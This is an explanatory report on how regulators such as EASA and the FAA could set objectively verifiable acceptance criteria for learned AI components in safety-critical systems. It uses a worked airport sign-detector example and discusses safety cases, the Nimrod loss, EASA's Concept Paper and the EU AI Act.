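# Objectively verifiable criteria for certifying AI components in safety-critical systems

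## What it means to certify a learned component

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure or kill people, such as an aircraft, a train or a radiotherapy machine. In certification, a public authority examines evidence about such a system and confirms in writing that it meets the safety rules. Some of these systems now contain a learned component, which consists of a model trained on data and the ordinary processing before and after it. A typical model is a neural network that finds signs in camera images. To certify a learned component, the authority needs acceptance criteria, which are the stated conditions that the evidence must meet. A criterion is objectively verifiable if competent assessors who apply a stated method to the same evidence reach the same verdict. Engineers have written such criteria for ordinary hardware and software for decades, but they have much less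 experience doing so for learned components, and regulators are still working out what to accept.

### Who certifies, and what the certificate permits

In civil aviation, the organisation that designs an aircraft applies for a type certificate from an authority, such as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the EU or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. EASA's *Aircraft certification* divides the procedure into four steps. First, the applicant presents the project, and the safety and environmental rules in force on the date of application become the "certification basis". Second, the applicant proposes a programme that pairs every rule in that basis with a way of showing compliance, and EASA has to accept the programme. In the third and longest step, the applicant must demonstrate compliance by analysis, simulation, ground tests and flight tests. EASA's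 experts review documents and witness tests, in more detail where the risk is higher. Fourth, if the demonstration satisfies them, EASA issues the certificate.

A type certificate approves a design. The FAA, in *How it Works* (2026), describes it as covering the aircraft and all its component parts, and issues a separate production certificate for mass production. An aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate to fly, according to the textbook *Airworthiness*. So a learned component gets its approval as part of a particular aircraft design. If the maker later retrains the network, the design has changed, and EASA requires approval for changes to a type as well as for new types.

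Acceptance criteria have to be set before testing. In the FAA's process, the applicant drafts plans that specify the tests, analyses and inspections for each regulation, and the FAA evaluates those plans to establish the criteria. Flight testing comes two phases later. For a learned component, the existing rules often leave open what should count as evidence, so the applicant and the authority have to agree on it case by case. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes an early example from Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works. Collins built a compact neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, in place of a heavier conventional computation. It sent the FAA a description of the network and its intended use, an account of the training data and procedure, and test results. The two sides then recorded an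 agreed method of compliance in a formal "issue paper".

### The sign detector

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works through a learned component, simple enough to follow in full, that detects the no-entry signs marking restricted areas at airports. A forward-facing camera on a taxiing aircraft records video, which a pre-processing step turns into a sequence of images. A deep convolutional network, a type of neural network common in image recognition, classifies each image as sign or no sign. A confirmation rule then combines the outputs for 12 images. If enough of them contain a detection, in any order, the rule confirms a sign and a controller alerts the crew. The wider system can also brake automatically, but Pai considers only the alert.

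The learned component here includes the network, the pre-processing and the confirmation rule, so it can succeed even when the network misses the sign in several images. A calculation that starts with the hazard determines how many misses the component can tolerate.

Pai assumes a top taxiing speed of 30 knots (about 15.4 metres per second), a pilot reaction time of 3 seconds, a maximum deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, and a required detection distance of 85 metres for the sign. On those figures, the aircraft rolls about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 while it brakes. That leaves about 19 metres, or a little over a second, for the system to collect the images and decide.

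Pilots are still supposed to see the sign themselves, and the alert is for moments when they are distracted. The system can fail by giving the crew no alert when there is a sign, or by giving them one when there is no sign. Pai concentrates on the missing alert.

### Verification and validation

Verification checks that a component meets its requirements, while validation checks that those requirements are the right ones. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its advisory circular on the main safety rule for aircraft systems, the FAA asks developers to validate that the requirements are complete and correct and to verify that the design meets them.

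Suppose the sign detector were required to detect signs at 60 metres instead of 85. A team could test it at 60 metres, find that it works every time, and so verify that it meets the requirement. But an aircraft at full taxiing speed cannot stop within 60 metres, and further testing against the same requirement would not reveal the mistake.

Machine-learning engineers use "validation" in a different sense from certification, which causes confusion. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) explains that their validation data are examples for tuning a model during development. A good score on those examples doesn't show whether the requirements are right.

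### Why nobody can trace a requirement to a weight

In conventional avionics software, engineers break each requirement down into more detailed ones until a programmer can write code for them, and they record the links between requirements and code. An assessor can then trace any line of code to the requirement it serves, or any requirement to its code. Engineers also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests have run. Code that no test has run suggests that a test is missing or that the code serves no requirement.

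A trained network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusted to fit the data, and no particular weight stands for "no-entry sign". Bezzecchi and colleagues add that structural coverage stops being informative, because every input exercises every neuron to some degree and a single test image can yield 100% coverage.

Agogino and colleagues place the break between general requirements and data. "Detect no-entry signs at 85 metres" is a good requirement, but nobody can write down, pixel by pixel, what such a sign looks like in rain. Labelled example images replace the detailed requirements a programmer would otherwise receive, so an assessor has to examine the images too. EASA (2026) likewise states, in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, that the behaviour of a machine-learning model "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop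 it".

Not everything in the component has this problem. The pre-processing and the confirmation rule are ordinary code, and conventional methods still work for them.

### A deterministic model with a failure probability

A static model stops learning before it goes into service. Its weights no longer change, so the same input always produces the same output. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, early approvals in the United States will concentrate on static models. Because nothing in such a model is random, giving it a failure probability may seem odd. If the network misses a sign in a certain image, it will miss it every time, and running that image again would add no information.

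Pai resolves this by placing the chance in the inputs. Call the model $f$, an input $x$ and the correct answer for that input $y$. Let $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ equal 1 if the model is wrong on $x$ and 0 if it is right, and let $\Pr_X(x)$ be the relative frequency with which $x$ turns up in use. Then

$$\Pr(f(x)\neq y)=\sum_{x}\mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr\nolimits_X(x)$$

The failure probability is the sum of the frequencies of all the inputs that the model gets wrong. Suppose that, of the sign images an aircraft meets, 90% show clear daylight, 8% rain and 2% a low sun behind the sign. If the network is right on every daylight and rain image and wrong on every low-sun image, its failure probability is 0.02. If the aircraft then moves to an airport whose taxiways face the sunset, where low sun makes up 10% of the images, the failure probability rises to 0.10 even though the network's weights are unchanged.

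A failure probability is therefore meaningful only for a particular model under particular conditions. Certification thus needs an operational domain (often called the operational design domain), which declares the conditions in which the component should work. For the sign detector, these might include the airports, weather, light, range of distances and sign designs. Besides these limits, Pai wants a careful account of how often the different inputs occur, because the formula depends on it. Agogino and colleagues warn that conditions in use rarely match those of development exactly, for instance in weather or time of day, and that a model typically does worse when they differ. Engineers call such a difference a distribution shift.

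### Safety objectives and assurance levels

The acceptable probability of a failure depends on its effects. Aviation grades these effects by severity and sets two separate requirements for each grade. The safety objective is the highest acceptable probability of the harmful failure, per hour, per flight or per other unit of exposure. The assurance level specifies how rigorous the development must be. The table combines the FAA's scale of severity and probability with the assurance levels of DO-178C, the standard for airborne software. The number of DO-178C objectives that software must meet at each level comes from Rapita Systems, which sells software-testing tools.

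| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour (order of magnitude) | Software assurance level | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E | 0 |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
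| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A | 71 |

The limit of one in a billion per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition came from rough estimates, which the FAA recounts in an appendix. In the 1960s the British authority, working on Concorde, estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from hazards in the design of aircraft systems. That gave a limit of one per 10 million flight hours for all such hazards together. To avoid adding up every hazard on every aircraft, the authority later assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, which is one in a billion. The FAA still uses the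 figure, but as one input to a judgement. A design that meets it on paper does not comply if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

Pai follows an earlier safety assessment in classing both failures of the sign detector's alert as minor, with a safety objective of one in 1,000 per flight hour. The FAA does not require applicants to show by calculation that they meet this objective for minor failures. Pai does the calculation anyway, and the example is useful because it demonstrates a method that would be needed for a function whose failures are more dangerous.

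Conventional practice gives hardware both a safety objective and an assurance level, but gives software only an assurance level. This practice rests on the FAA's distinction between a failure, in which a part no longer functions as intended, and an error, such as a design mistake. Engineers can measure the rate at which pumps wear out, but a programming mistake is present from the start and has to be found and removed. Pai departs from this convention by assigning a probability to the learned component's wrong outputs and including it in the system's failure calculation, and expects regulators to require the same.

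The formula above could also describe a programming mistake, since that too produces wrong outputs on only some inputs. But while developers can aim to remove every known mistake from a program, a model that generalises from a sample of images will usually get some new images wrong even if its developers did everything properly. Somebody therefore has to decide how many wrong answers are acceptable.

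### Process, property and performance

Criteria for a learned component come in three kinds, and they call for different evidence.

A process criterion concerns whether the team carried out a particular step in development. For the sign detector, one such criterion might be that the training procedure never had access to the test images. An assessor can verify this from records, but a team can follow every step and still produce a poor detector.

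A property criterion makes a claim about every input in a stated set. The usual example is robustness, which Agogino and colleagues define as intended behaviour that persists when the input varies within specified bounds. A criterion might require that changing the brightness of any image in a given collection by up to 10% never turns a detection into a miss. A thousand successful trials would not prove this claim, because a single counterexample refutes it and there could be one among the untried changes.

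Performance criteria allow the component to fail sometimes but limit how often. For example, they may limit the miss rate, which is the share of real signs that the component fails to detect. The evidence is statistical and holds only for conditions like those of the test.

Regulators disagree about how much weight to give the development process and how much to give the performance of the finished model. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA had concerns about the draft international standard for machine learning in aviation because it emphasised the development process over evaluation of the model that flies. Performance criteria relate most directly to the hazard, which supports the FAA's view. However, Agogino and colleagues point out that the usual performance figures are hard to relate to safety objectives. The sign detector's objective limits how often, per flight hour, a crew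 goes without a warning, whereas the network's test score is calculated per image.

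## Why standards ask for criteria that can be checked objectively

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publish standards for almost every industry, require that somebody be able to check every requirement in a standard. Regulators may disagree about process and performance, but this condition applies to every kind of requirement.

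### The drafting rules

The two organisations work under the ISO/IEC Directives. Part 1, recently reissued (ISO/IEC, 2026), covers procedure, and Part 2 covers structure and wording. The ninth edition of Part 2, from 2021, appears to be current, since the Japanese standards bodies JISC/JSA (2026) quote a passage of Part 1 that still refers to it.

The ISO/IEC Directives, Part 2, define a requirement as an expression that "conveys objectively verifiable criteria to be fulfilled" and allows no deviation from them if a user wants to claim conformance. A sentence that nobody can check is therefore not a requirement, however strict it sounds. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that the choice of verb matters too, with "shall" marking a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility.

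Under a separate principle of verifiability, drafters may include only requirements that can be verified. This rules out phrases such as "sufficiently strong", which two engineers can interpret differently. It also rules out requirements on a product's stability, reliability or lifetime unless a known test can confirm them in a reasonably short time. A manufacturer's guarantee is not a substitute for such a test. The need for a short test is a problem for aviation, where directly testing the one-in-a-billion limit on catastrophic failures would take billions of flight hours.

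Part 2 also says that, where possible, a requirement should state what the product must achieve and leave the maker free to decide how. "The sign detector shall use a convolutional network with at least 20 layers" is a design requirement. Any assessor could check it by counting, but it has little to do with safety and would exclude a better detector built another way. "The sign detector shall detect no-entry signs at 85 metres" is a performance requirement and relates much more directly to the hazard. However, an assessor can't check it until somebody specifies which signs, in what weather, over how many images and with how many misses allowed. The preference for performance requirements is therefore in some tension with the need for verifiable ones, because design features are often the easiest to verify.

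Part 2 is mandatory for ISO and IEC committees. The two organisations also publish a guide for regulators, buyers and others who draft requirements, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026). Its first edition, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2009), advises drafters to keep requirements for the product separate from rules about who assesses it. Under this advice, drafters should put sampling and test methods with the product requirements, but not a demand for a particular type of laboratory. A drafting note in *Assessment criteria*, from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), states that every requirement needs a means of verification and that the assessment criteria must include pass and fail verdicts.

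### What checkable criteria are good for

The most obvious benefit is consistency. The 2009 guide calls for enough detail to make assessment results "comparable and reproducible", whether the assessor is the maker, a buyer or an independent body, and the 2026 edition keeps both principles. Suppose a criterion required the sign detector to work "reliably in poor visibility". The maker might test it in light rain at noon, and the authority's expert might test it in fog at dusk. They could reach opposite verdicts even if both tested carefully.

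Checkable criteria also give an applicant specific grounds for contesting a refusal. If an authority refuses a certificate because the detector is "not robust enough", the applicant can only offer a competing opinion. If the criterion instead allows at most 5 misses in 1,000 images from a stated collection, and the authority counts 9, the applicant can recount the misses, dispute the labels, or argue that four of the missed images show conditions outside the operational domain. An appeal body can settle such a dispute, and an accident investigator can use the same record to challenge an approval.

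Competitors also benefit from criteria that can be checked objectively. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, quotes the Commission's view that standards can help to establish a level playing field, in particular for small and medium-sized companies. Vague criteria favour companies that already know what an assessor tends to accept, or that can afford a long negotiation. Collins Aerospace, for example, reached an agreement with the FAA on its altitude adviser. This was a sensible way to start, but a competitor with a different network may have to negotiate its own agreement, and nothing guarantees that the two will be equally demanding.

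Commercial pressure is another reason for objective criteria. By the time of the final tests, the maker has usually spent years on the component and has customers waiting. If the criterion is vague, an assessor under pressure can pass the component without breaking any rule. A limit fixed beforehand makes such a concession visible, because somebody has to change the number and sign the change. The pressure doesn't disappear, and some of it moves to the earlier negotiation over the limit.

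In the European Union, a standard can also have legal effect. EU product law often sets requirements in general terms, and the Commission asks the European standards organisations to write standards that fill in the detail. Once the Commission has cited such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product that follows it meets the corresponding legal requirements (a "presumption of conformity"). The EU's AI Act uses this mechanism for high-risk AI systems. According to Bisconti and Galisai, the presumption shifts the burden of evidence, because the maker can point to a shared method instead of defending its own approach in detail.

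The presumption would make little sense if nobody could check whether a maker had followed the standard. The JRC therefore rules out documents that contain only guidance and recommendations, and warns that many abstract or open-ended requirements would be counterproductive. Each standard must also include an annex showing which clause supports which legal provision. Bisconti and Galisai warn that a vague annex weakens the presumption and makes litigation more likely.

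### Objective does not mean numerical

A criterion can be objectively verifiable without containing a measured quantity. DO-178C assigns no failure rate to software, on the grounds that no known method could estimate one with enough confidence. Instead, it sets objectives for the development process that an assessor can mark as met or not met. For example, developers must trace requirements to code, and for more critical software, someone independent of the developer must do some of the checks.

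One of these objectives is structural coverage, which becomes stricter as the assurance level rises. Suppose the sign detector's controller contains this instruction: if there are enough detections and the aircraft is moving, alert the crew. At level C, the tests must execute every statement, so one test that triggers the alert is enough. At level B, they must also make each decision both true and false, which takes a second test with no alert. At level A, they must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes three tests: one with both conditions true, one with too few detections while the aircraft is moving, and one with enough detections while it is stationary.

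The extra test can catch mistakes. If the programmer wrote "or" where the requirement specifies "and", a test with both conditions true produces an alert under either version, and a test with both false produces none. Those two tests satisfy level B but miss the mistake. The level A tests expose it, because the faulty code alerts the crew when the aircraft is stationary.

Code coverage is informative for ordinary software because the software takes different paths in different situations. A neural network typically applies the same multiplications and additions to a sunny image and a foggy one, with only the numbers differing, so a single image can yield full coverage.

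A criterion that can be checked objectively is enforceable, but it is not necessarily relevant to safety. The criterion "tests shall execute 100% of the code" is still objective for the network, since every assessor would agree that the tests had met it. But a single image taken in sunshine could be enough to meet it, even if the detector missed every sign in the rain.

A criterion can be objective even if test runs don't all give identical outputs. Developers usually train a network on powerful computers and then convert it for a small processor on the aircraft, and Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that this can introduce subtle discrepancies. Other AI systems vary from run to run even on one machine. Bisconti and Galisai therefore want standards to define reproducibility as the stability of a measured property when conditions vary in a controlled way. For the sign detector, a criterion could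 limit how much the miss rate may change between the training computers and the aircraft's processor, without requiring identical confidence scores.

### The case for goals and arguments

Many safety engineers think it is a mistake to start with detailed criteria. In *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation*, Penny, Eaton and colleagues explain the goal-based alternative with the example of a cliff. A prescriptive rule would require a rail one metre high at the edge, whereas a goal-based rule would require the owner to prevent people from falling over and let the owner choose how.

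If a rule requires a rail along a drop, an inspector can check the rail with a tape measure. But an owner who has installed it has complied even if the edge is crumbling or small children can crawl under the rail, and people can still fall. A goal of preventing falls makes the owner responsible for the actual danger and allows solutions the regulator has not thought of, such as moving the path. This matters for learned components because detailed rules mostly record what worked for earlier technology. A regulator that insisted on structural coverage would get a result of 100% and learn almost nothing about the component, whereas a goal-based regulator could ask what coverage was meant to achieve and look for other evidence of it.

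When no means of compliance is prescribed, the regulator needs another way to judge compliance. This is usually an assurance case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An assurance case about safety is also called a "safety case", which is the older term. Sujan et al. (2016) reviewed practice in six UK industries and give petrochemical plants as one example of facilities that must submit a safety case to a regulator.

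An assurance case can keep the familiar technical measures. In a discussion among system-safety engineers, Tracy (2014) expected safety cases to include the same measures, but with a justification of why they are sufficient and appropriate, which prescription does not require. The slides *The Recent Trend to Assurance Cases Pros and Cons* also criticize software standards for concentrating on the process and containing almost nothing about the product, whereas classical engineering standards prescribe the product's properties in detail. A safety case does at least have to make claims about the product.

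The Overarching Properties are an attempt to apply this thinking to aircraft. The FAA and industry experts developed them in the 2010s as a possible alternative to the long lists of objectives in standards such as DO-178C. Michael Holloway of NASA explains the three properties in *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (2019). "Intent" means the defined behaviour correctly and completely captures what people want from the system. "Correctness" means the implementation behaves as defined under foreseeable operating conditions. "Innocuity" means parts of the implementation that the defined behaviour does not require have no unacceptable impact. An applicant would argue, with evidence, that the product has all three.

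Intent and correctness correspond roughly to validation and verification. Innocuity addresses one of the concerns behind structural coverage, which is code that serves no requirement. Nobody can identify the superfluous weights in a network, but an applicant could look for unwanted behaviour, for instance by testing whether the detector mistakes red advertising boards for no-entry signs. The applicant could then argue that any remaining unwanted behaviour is harmless. The properties allow such evidence but do not specify how much is enough, so two assessors could disagree about the same argument.

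Critics of measurable criteria make two further objections. First, developers start to aim for the measure instead of what it stands for. If a score on a fixed set of images decides approval, they have a reason to improve that score whether or not the detector gets better on real taxiways. Second, technical language can hide value judgements. If the confirmation rule requires fewer detections, the crew will miss fewer warnings but get more false ones. Deciding how many false alerts to accept to avoid one missed sign is a judgement about crews and passengers, but a standard may state it only as "4 of 12 images".

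Defining "risk" can involve choosing whose interests to protect. The JRC observes that existing international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas the AI Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A company could therefore pass a rigorous audit of its risk management under those standards without having examined these risks to individuals.

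Setting a limit does involve a value judgment, as critics say, but with vague wording, individual assessors still have to make that judgment, and they may make it differently and never explain it. People can at least object to a written limit, provided that the standard includes the reasoning behind it, as the FAA does for its one-in-a-billion figure. The objection about proxies is harder to answer, and structural coverage for neural networks is a clear example of the problem.

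### What went wrong with the Nimrod

The best-known evidence against safety cases comes from the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, on 2 September 2006. It caught fire over Afghanistan after air-to-air refuelling, when leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had been declared safe in a safety case finished the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the loss for the British government and published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

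The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of the review in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. Haddon-Cave found it "riddled with errors" and blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Parallel Project Training's summary, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, reports that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The hazard of a fire around the hot pipe was in both groups.

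In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that the crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base had no part in the aircraft's safety case and that very few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session. He considered many military safety cases "self-fulfilling prophesies" that argued an aircraft was safe instead of examining what might make it unsafe.

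Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people whose task is to show in a safety case that a system is safe will tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. She also found little evidence that safety cases work as a basis for regulation. Wilkinson, in a review of her paper on the website of the US Chemical Safety Board, agreed that evidence is lacking but pointed out that this doesn't show safety cases are ineffective either. Major accidents are rare, and it is difficult to show that a safety case prevented one or to separate its effect from other influences. He also thought that Leveson gave the Nimrod too much weight compared with the work of researchers who had found benefits. Researchers who work on safety cases concede in *Safety Cases* (2020) that there is little empirical evidence of those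 benefits.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he still calls "invaluable" when people use them properly. He recommended renaming them "Risk Cases", bringing the work back in-house, making them much shorter and giving operators and maintainers a major role. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York, had similarly proposed that a case's central claim should be that the risks are under control, since no system is absolutely safe. Kelly also stressed that a case needs someone with the skill to challenge its assumptions, as well as someone to write it. He and his colleague Ibrahim Habli warned that diagrams in the Goal Structuring Notation, which breaks a claim down into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence, can create an illusion of truth. A large diagram may look thorough even when the reasoning in it is poor.

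The Nimrod case supports checkable criteria more strongly than it supports abandoning safety arguments. A rule that no hazard may remain open at sign-off would have stopped the process, and a clerk could have applied it. But the same rule would have rewarded anyone who closed hazards on paper without examining them, and the review did describe the work as a "tickbox" exercise. Both checklists and safety arguments can produce safety that exists only on paper. Lord Cullen, the judge who investigated the 1999 rail collision at Ladbroke Grove in London, had already been worried about something similar. Haddon-Cave recounts that a former railway inspector told Cullen's inquiry that auditors of safety cases tended to chase paper trails and seldom asked whether the case itself was adequate.

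### How the arguments apply to learned components

Process criteria can be applied consistently and fairly, because assessors can check them against records and applicants can contest a wrong finding. But the objection that checkable criteria are only proxies for safety applies most strongly to them, since they do not measure the detector at all. They are worth keeping where a failed step would undermine other evidence. For example, if the test images leaked into training, the miss rate on those images is little evidence of how often the detector will miss objects in new ones.

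The case for objective checking is very strong for property criteria, because any assessor can reproduce a counterexample and commercial pressure can't invalidate it. The weak point is the choice of property. Engineers may pick a limit on brightness because they have a tool that can prove it, even though rain on the lens is the bigger danger.

Performance criteria take more work to make objective. Two assessors who each collect their own images will measure different miss rates for the same detector, so the criterion has to specify the conditions, the sampling and how to account for chance. It also has to set a limit, and the objection about values is strongest here. Bisconti and Galisai argue that general AI standards cannot set such limits, because a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They would have general standards define the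 methods and sector standards set the numbers. JRC also doubts that a standard can prescribe accuracy thresholds for every high-risk system, and wants makers to show that the thresholds they choose are appropriate.

That demonstration is an argument, and so is the claim that the criteria together cover the hazards. Some researchers have tried to quantify how much confidence such an argument deserves. The assessor still has to ask what the argument leaves out, and the people who operate and maintain the system are often the most likely to know.

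## What current rules and standards require

None of the main laws and standards for learned components prescribes a miss rate. Regulators limit harm, as with the FAA's limit of one minor failure per 1,000 flight hours, and a few rules specify how a finished vehicle must behave in a given situation. But the applicant usually has to work out how often the model itself may be wrong. The documents can be compared by what the applicant must measure, who sets the threshold, and what the assessor still has to judge. Several of the most detailed ones are drafts that nobody has to follow yet.

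### EASA's Concept Paper

EASA published Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper is guidance, and EASA warns that following it does not guarantee approval. But EASA reported in its 2023 AI Roadmap 2.0 that it was already applying its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. An authority writes a special condition when a design has a novel feature that the existing rules don't cover, and the applicant must meet it. The UK CAA's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* explains that the current specifications for small aeroplanes are not adequate for machine learning.

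Issue 02 covers systems that support a human decision-maker (Level 1) and systems that can act on their own while a person oversees them and can override them (Level 2). The sign detector's alert belongs to Level 1. The levels describe how much authority a system has, which EASA treats as largely independent of how dangerous a failure would be.

EASA uses assurance levels to classify how dangerous a failure would be. At first, it will accept a learned component in an aircraft only at level C or below, which broadly excludes functions whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. It set this limit because there is little operational experience and there is not yet an accepted way to meet some of the objectives for the highest levels. The limit is stricter for air traffic systems, which use different scales, because EASA also excludes the grade it equates with level C. Models trained without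 labelled data (unsupervised learning) are eligible only at level D, and models that continue to learn in service are not eligible.

In conventional aircraft, a critical function can sometimes use components with lower assurance levels if they are independent and back each other up. EASA's Issue 02 prevents designers from avoiding such limits this way, because it does not allow them to lower the level of any item inside a learned component. This seems sensible, since two sign detectors trained on similar images could easily miss the same signs. Pai's detector is still eligible, because a minor failure requires only level D.

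### What EASA asks applicants to measure

Issue 02 introduces "learning assurance", which adapts conventional development assurance to models trained on data. The applicant has to show that errors in the learning process have been identified and that the component meets its requirements, generalises to new inputs and is robust.

Applicants should first check that each data set is representative of the operational domain. For simple parameters such as time of day or image brightness, they can use ordinary statistical tests to compare the data set's distribution with the domain's. EASA cautions that such parameters may be too shallow for images, because nobody can list every possible background. It also wants applicants to set the requirements for choosing a statistical test beforehand, so that they don't pick one that happens to justify the data they already have. The test images must share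 no data points with the images used for training and tuning. If the detector fails and the team changes the data or the training, the old test set may no longer be valid, and the team may need a new one.

The data must also cover the whole domain. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes this as a demand for evidence that no safety gaps exist. It adds that EASA suggests dividing the domain into small boxes and checking how much data falls into each. This works well for a few parameters. If a team describes the taxiway scene by six parameters, such as distance, light and rain, and divides each into five bands, it gets 15,625 boxes. With ten parameters it gets almost 10 million, and most will contain no images.

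Applicants then measure the model's performance on the test set and examine whether it is stable and robust. EASA distinguishes the stability of the learning algorithm from that of the trained model. To check the algorithm, a team can replace some training images or start from different initial weights, train again and compare the results. To check the trained model, the team adds disturbances expected in use, such as camera noise, and checks their effect on the output throughout the operational domain. Robustness tests cover harsher cases, including snow and fog, images from outside the domain, and inputs designed to fool the network. EASA considers mathematical proof promising here but so far limited to local evaluations. For the sign detector, such a proof could cover small changes to particular images, as in the earlier brightness example, but not all images of signs in rain.

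After converting the network to run on the aircraft's processor, the applicant has to verify that the network's properties still hold and evaluate its performance on the test set again.

### The generalisation bound

One objective, LM-04, asks for "quantifiable generalisation bounds". Here $E_{in}$ is the model's error on its training data $D$, and $E_{out}$ is its expected error in operation. The generalisation gap $G$ is the difference between them:

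$$G(f,D)=\left|E_{out}(f)-E_{in}(f,D)\right|$$

A bound is a probabilistic claim about this gap:

$$\Pr\nolimits_{D}\big(G(f,D)<\varepsilon\big)>1-\delta$$

The probability is over the sets of training images the team could have collected. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, the claim is that more than 95% of training sets of that size would produce a detector whose error in operation is within one percentage point of its training error. This assumes that training and operational images come from the same distribution.

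EASA gives a classical bound that depends on the number of training examples, $N$, and on the "VC dimension" $d$, a measure of how complicated the patterns are that a family of models can fit:

$$G(f,D)<\sqrt{\frac{d\,\log(2N/d)+\log(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

Suppose the sign detector's network has a VC dimension of a million and the team has a million training images. With natural logarithms, the formula limits the gap to 83 percentage points, which is useless. To lower that limit to one point, the team would need about 124 billion images. EASA acknowledges that bounds for large models are often too loose without an unreasonable amount of training data. It suggests that applicants can instead derive a bound from a large separate test set, because that bound doesn't depend on the model's complexity.

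An assessor can check objectively whether the applicant has supplied a bound, but even a bound of 83 points is quantifiable. The objective is useful because the applicant must also turn the gap into a safety margin on the required performance. EASA appears to leave LM-04 to the applicant's discretion at level D. That would explain why it admits unsupervised models only at that level, since it cites the difficulty of bounding their generalisation as a reason for the restriction. If LM-04 is discretionary at level D, the sign detector's developers would not have to supply a bound.

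### The applicant sets the limits

For all these measurements, EASA leaves the choice of metrics and acceptable levels to the applicant, on the grounds that they generally depend on the use case. Suppose the applicant sets a maximum miss rate of 5% per image and measures 4.2%. Every assessor can agree that the detector met the limit. But an applicant with a weaker detector could have set the limit at 15%, and the test alone would not show that this was too lenient.

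The assessor therefore has to judge whether the limit follows from the hazard. EASA describes steps for connecting the two and asks applicants to identify sources of uncertainty, mitigate their effects, and define metrics and thresholds for use in service. Issue 02 is quite demanding about what to measure, but much of the protection it offers depends on the safety assessment used to set the limits.

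### Aviation rules in preparation

EASA intended the Concept Paper to lead to formal rules, and on 10 November 2025 it published its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The proposal contains "detailed specifications", which do not bind applicants in the way a regulation does. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), it sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and applies to systems that assist people or cooperate with them. The comment period closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not yet published its responses.

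The proposal is unlikely to set limits for particular functions. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the proposal's requirements as technology-independent. A second proposal will adapt these general requirements to individual domains, and numerical limits would fit more naturally there. EASA's terms of reference list the affected regulations, including those on aerodromes, air traffic management and ground equipment. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* places this rulemaking in a phase that runs until 2027.

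EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the new issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules and knowledge. It also explores "advanced automation" (Level 3), where the human user may supervise remotely or not be present at all. Issue 03 is the last concept paper planned under the current roadmap.

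EASA shows little sign of intending to set thresholds itself. In its paper for the September conference of aviation authorities, it suggests asking applicants how they verified that a model performs at "an appropriate level" and has the necessary generalisation and robustness, but it does not specify that level.

The industry is writing its own standard in parallel. EUROCAE, a European body for aviation standards, and SAE International, its American counterpart in this project, plan to publish the same text as ED-324 and ARP6983. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026, but the working group's next meeting is on 7 December, so the date could slip. Supporting information and worked use cases are not due until June 2027. The FAA was concerned that the draft emphasised process over evaluation of the finished model. This matters because once authorities accept such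 a standard, applicants can cite it instead of negotiating everything from the beginning, as they already cite DO-178C for ordinary software.

EASA may approve the first AI systems before the rules are in place. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected EASA to start with systems that warn crews of a runway overrun, then move to systems that detect other aircraft. EASA's September account of its work mentions no completed approval.

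### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act has been in force since August 2024, but its obligations apply in stages. For high-risk systems, Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout the system's life. The maker must state the system's accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. Article 9 also requires the maker to define metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose, and then test the system against them.

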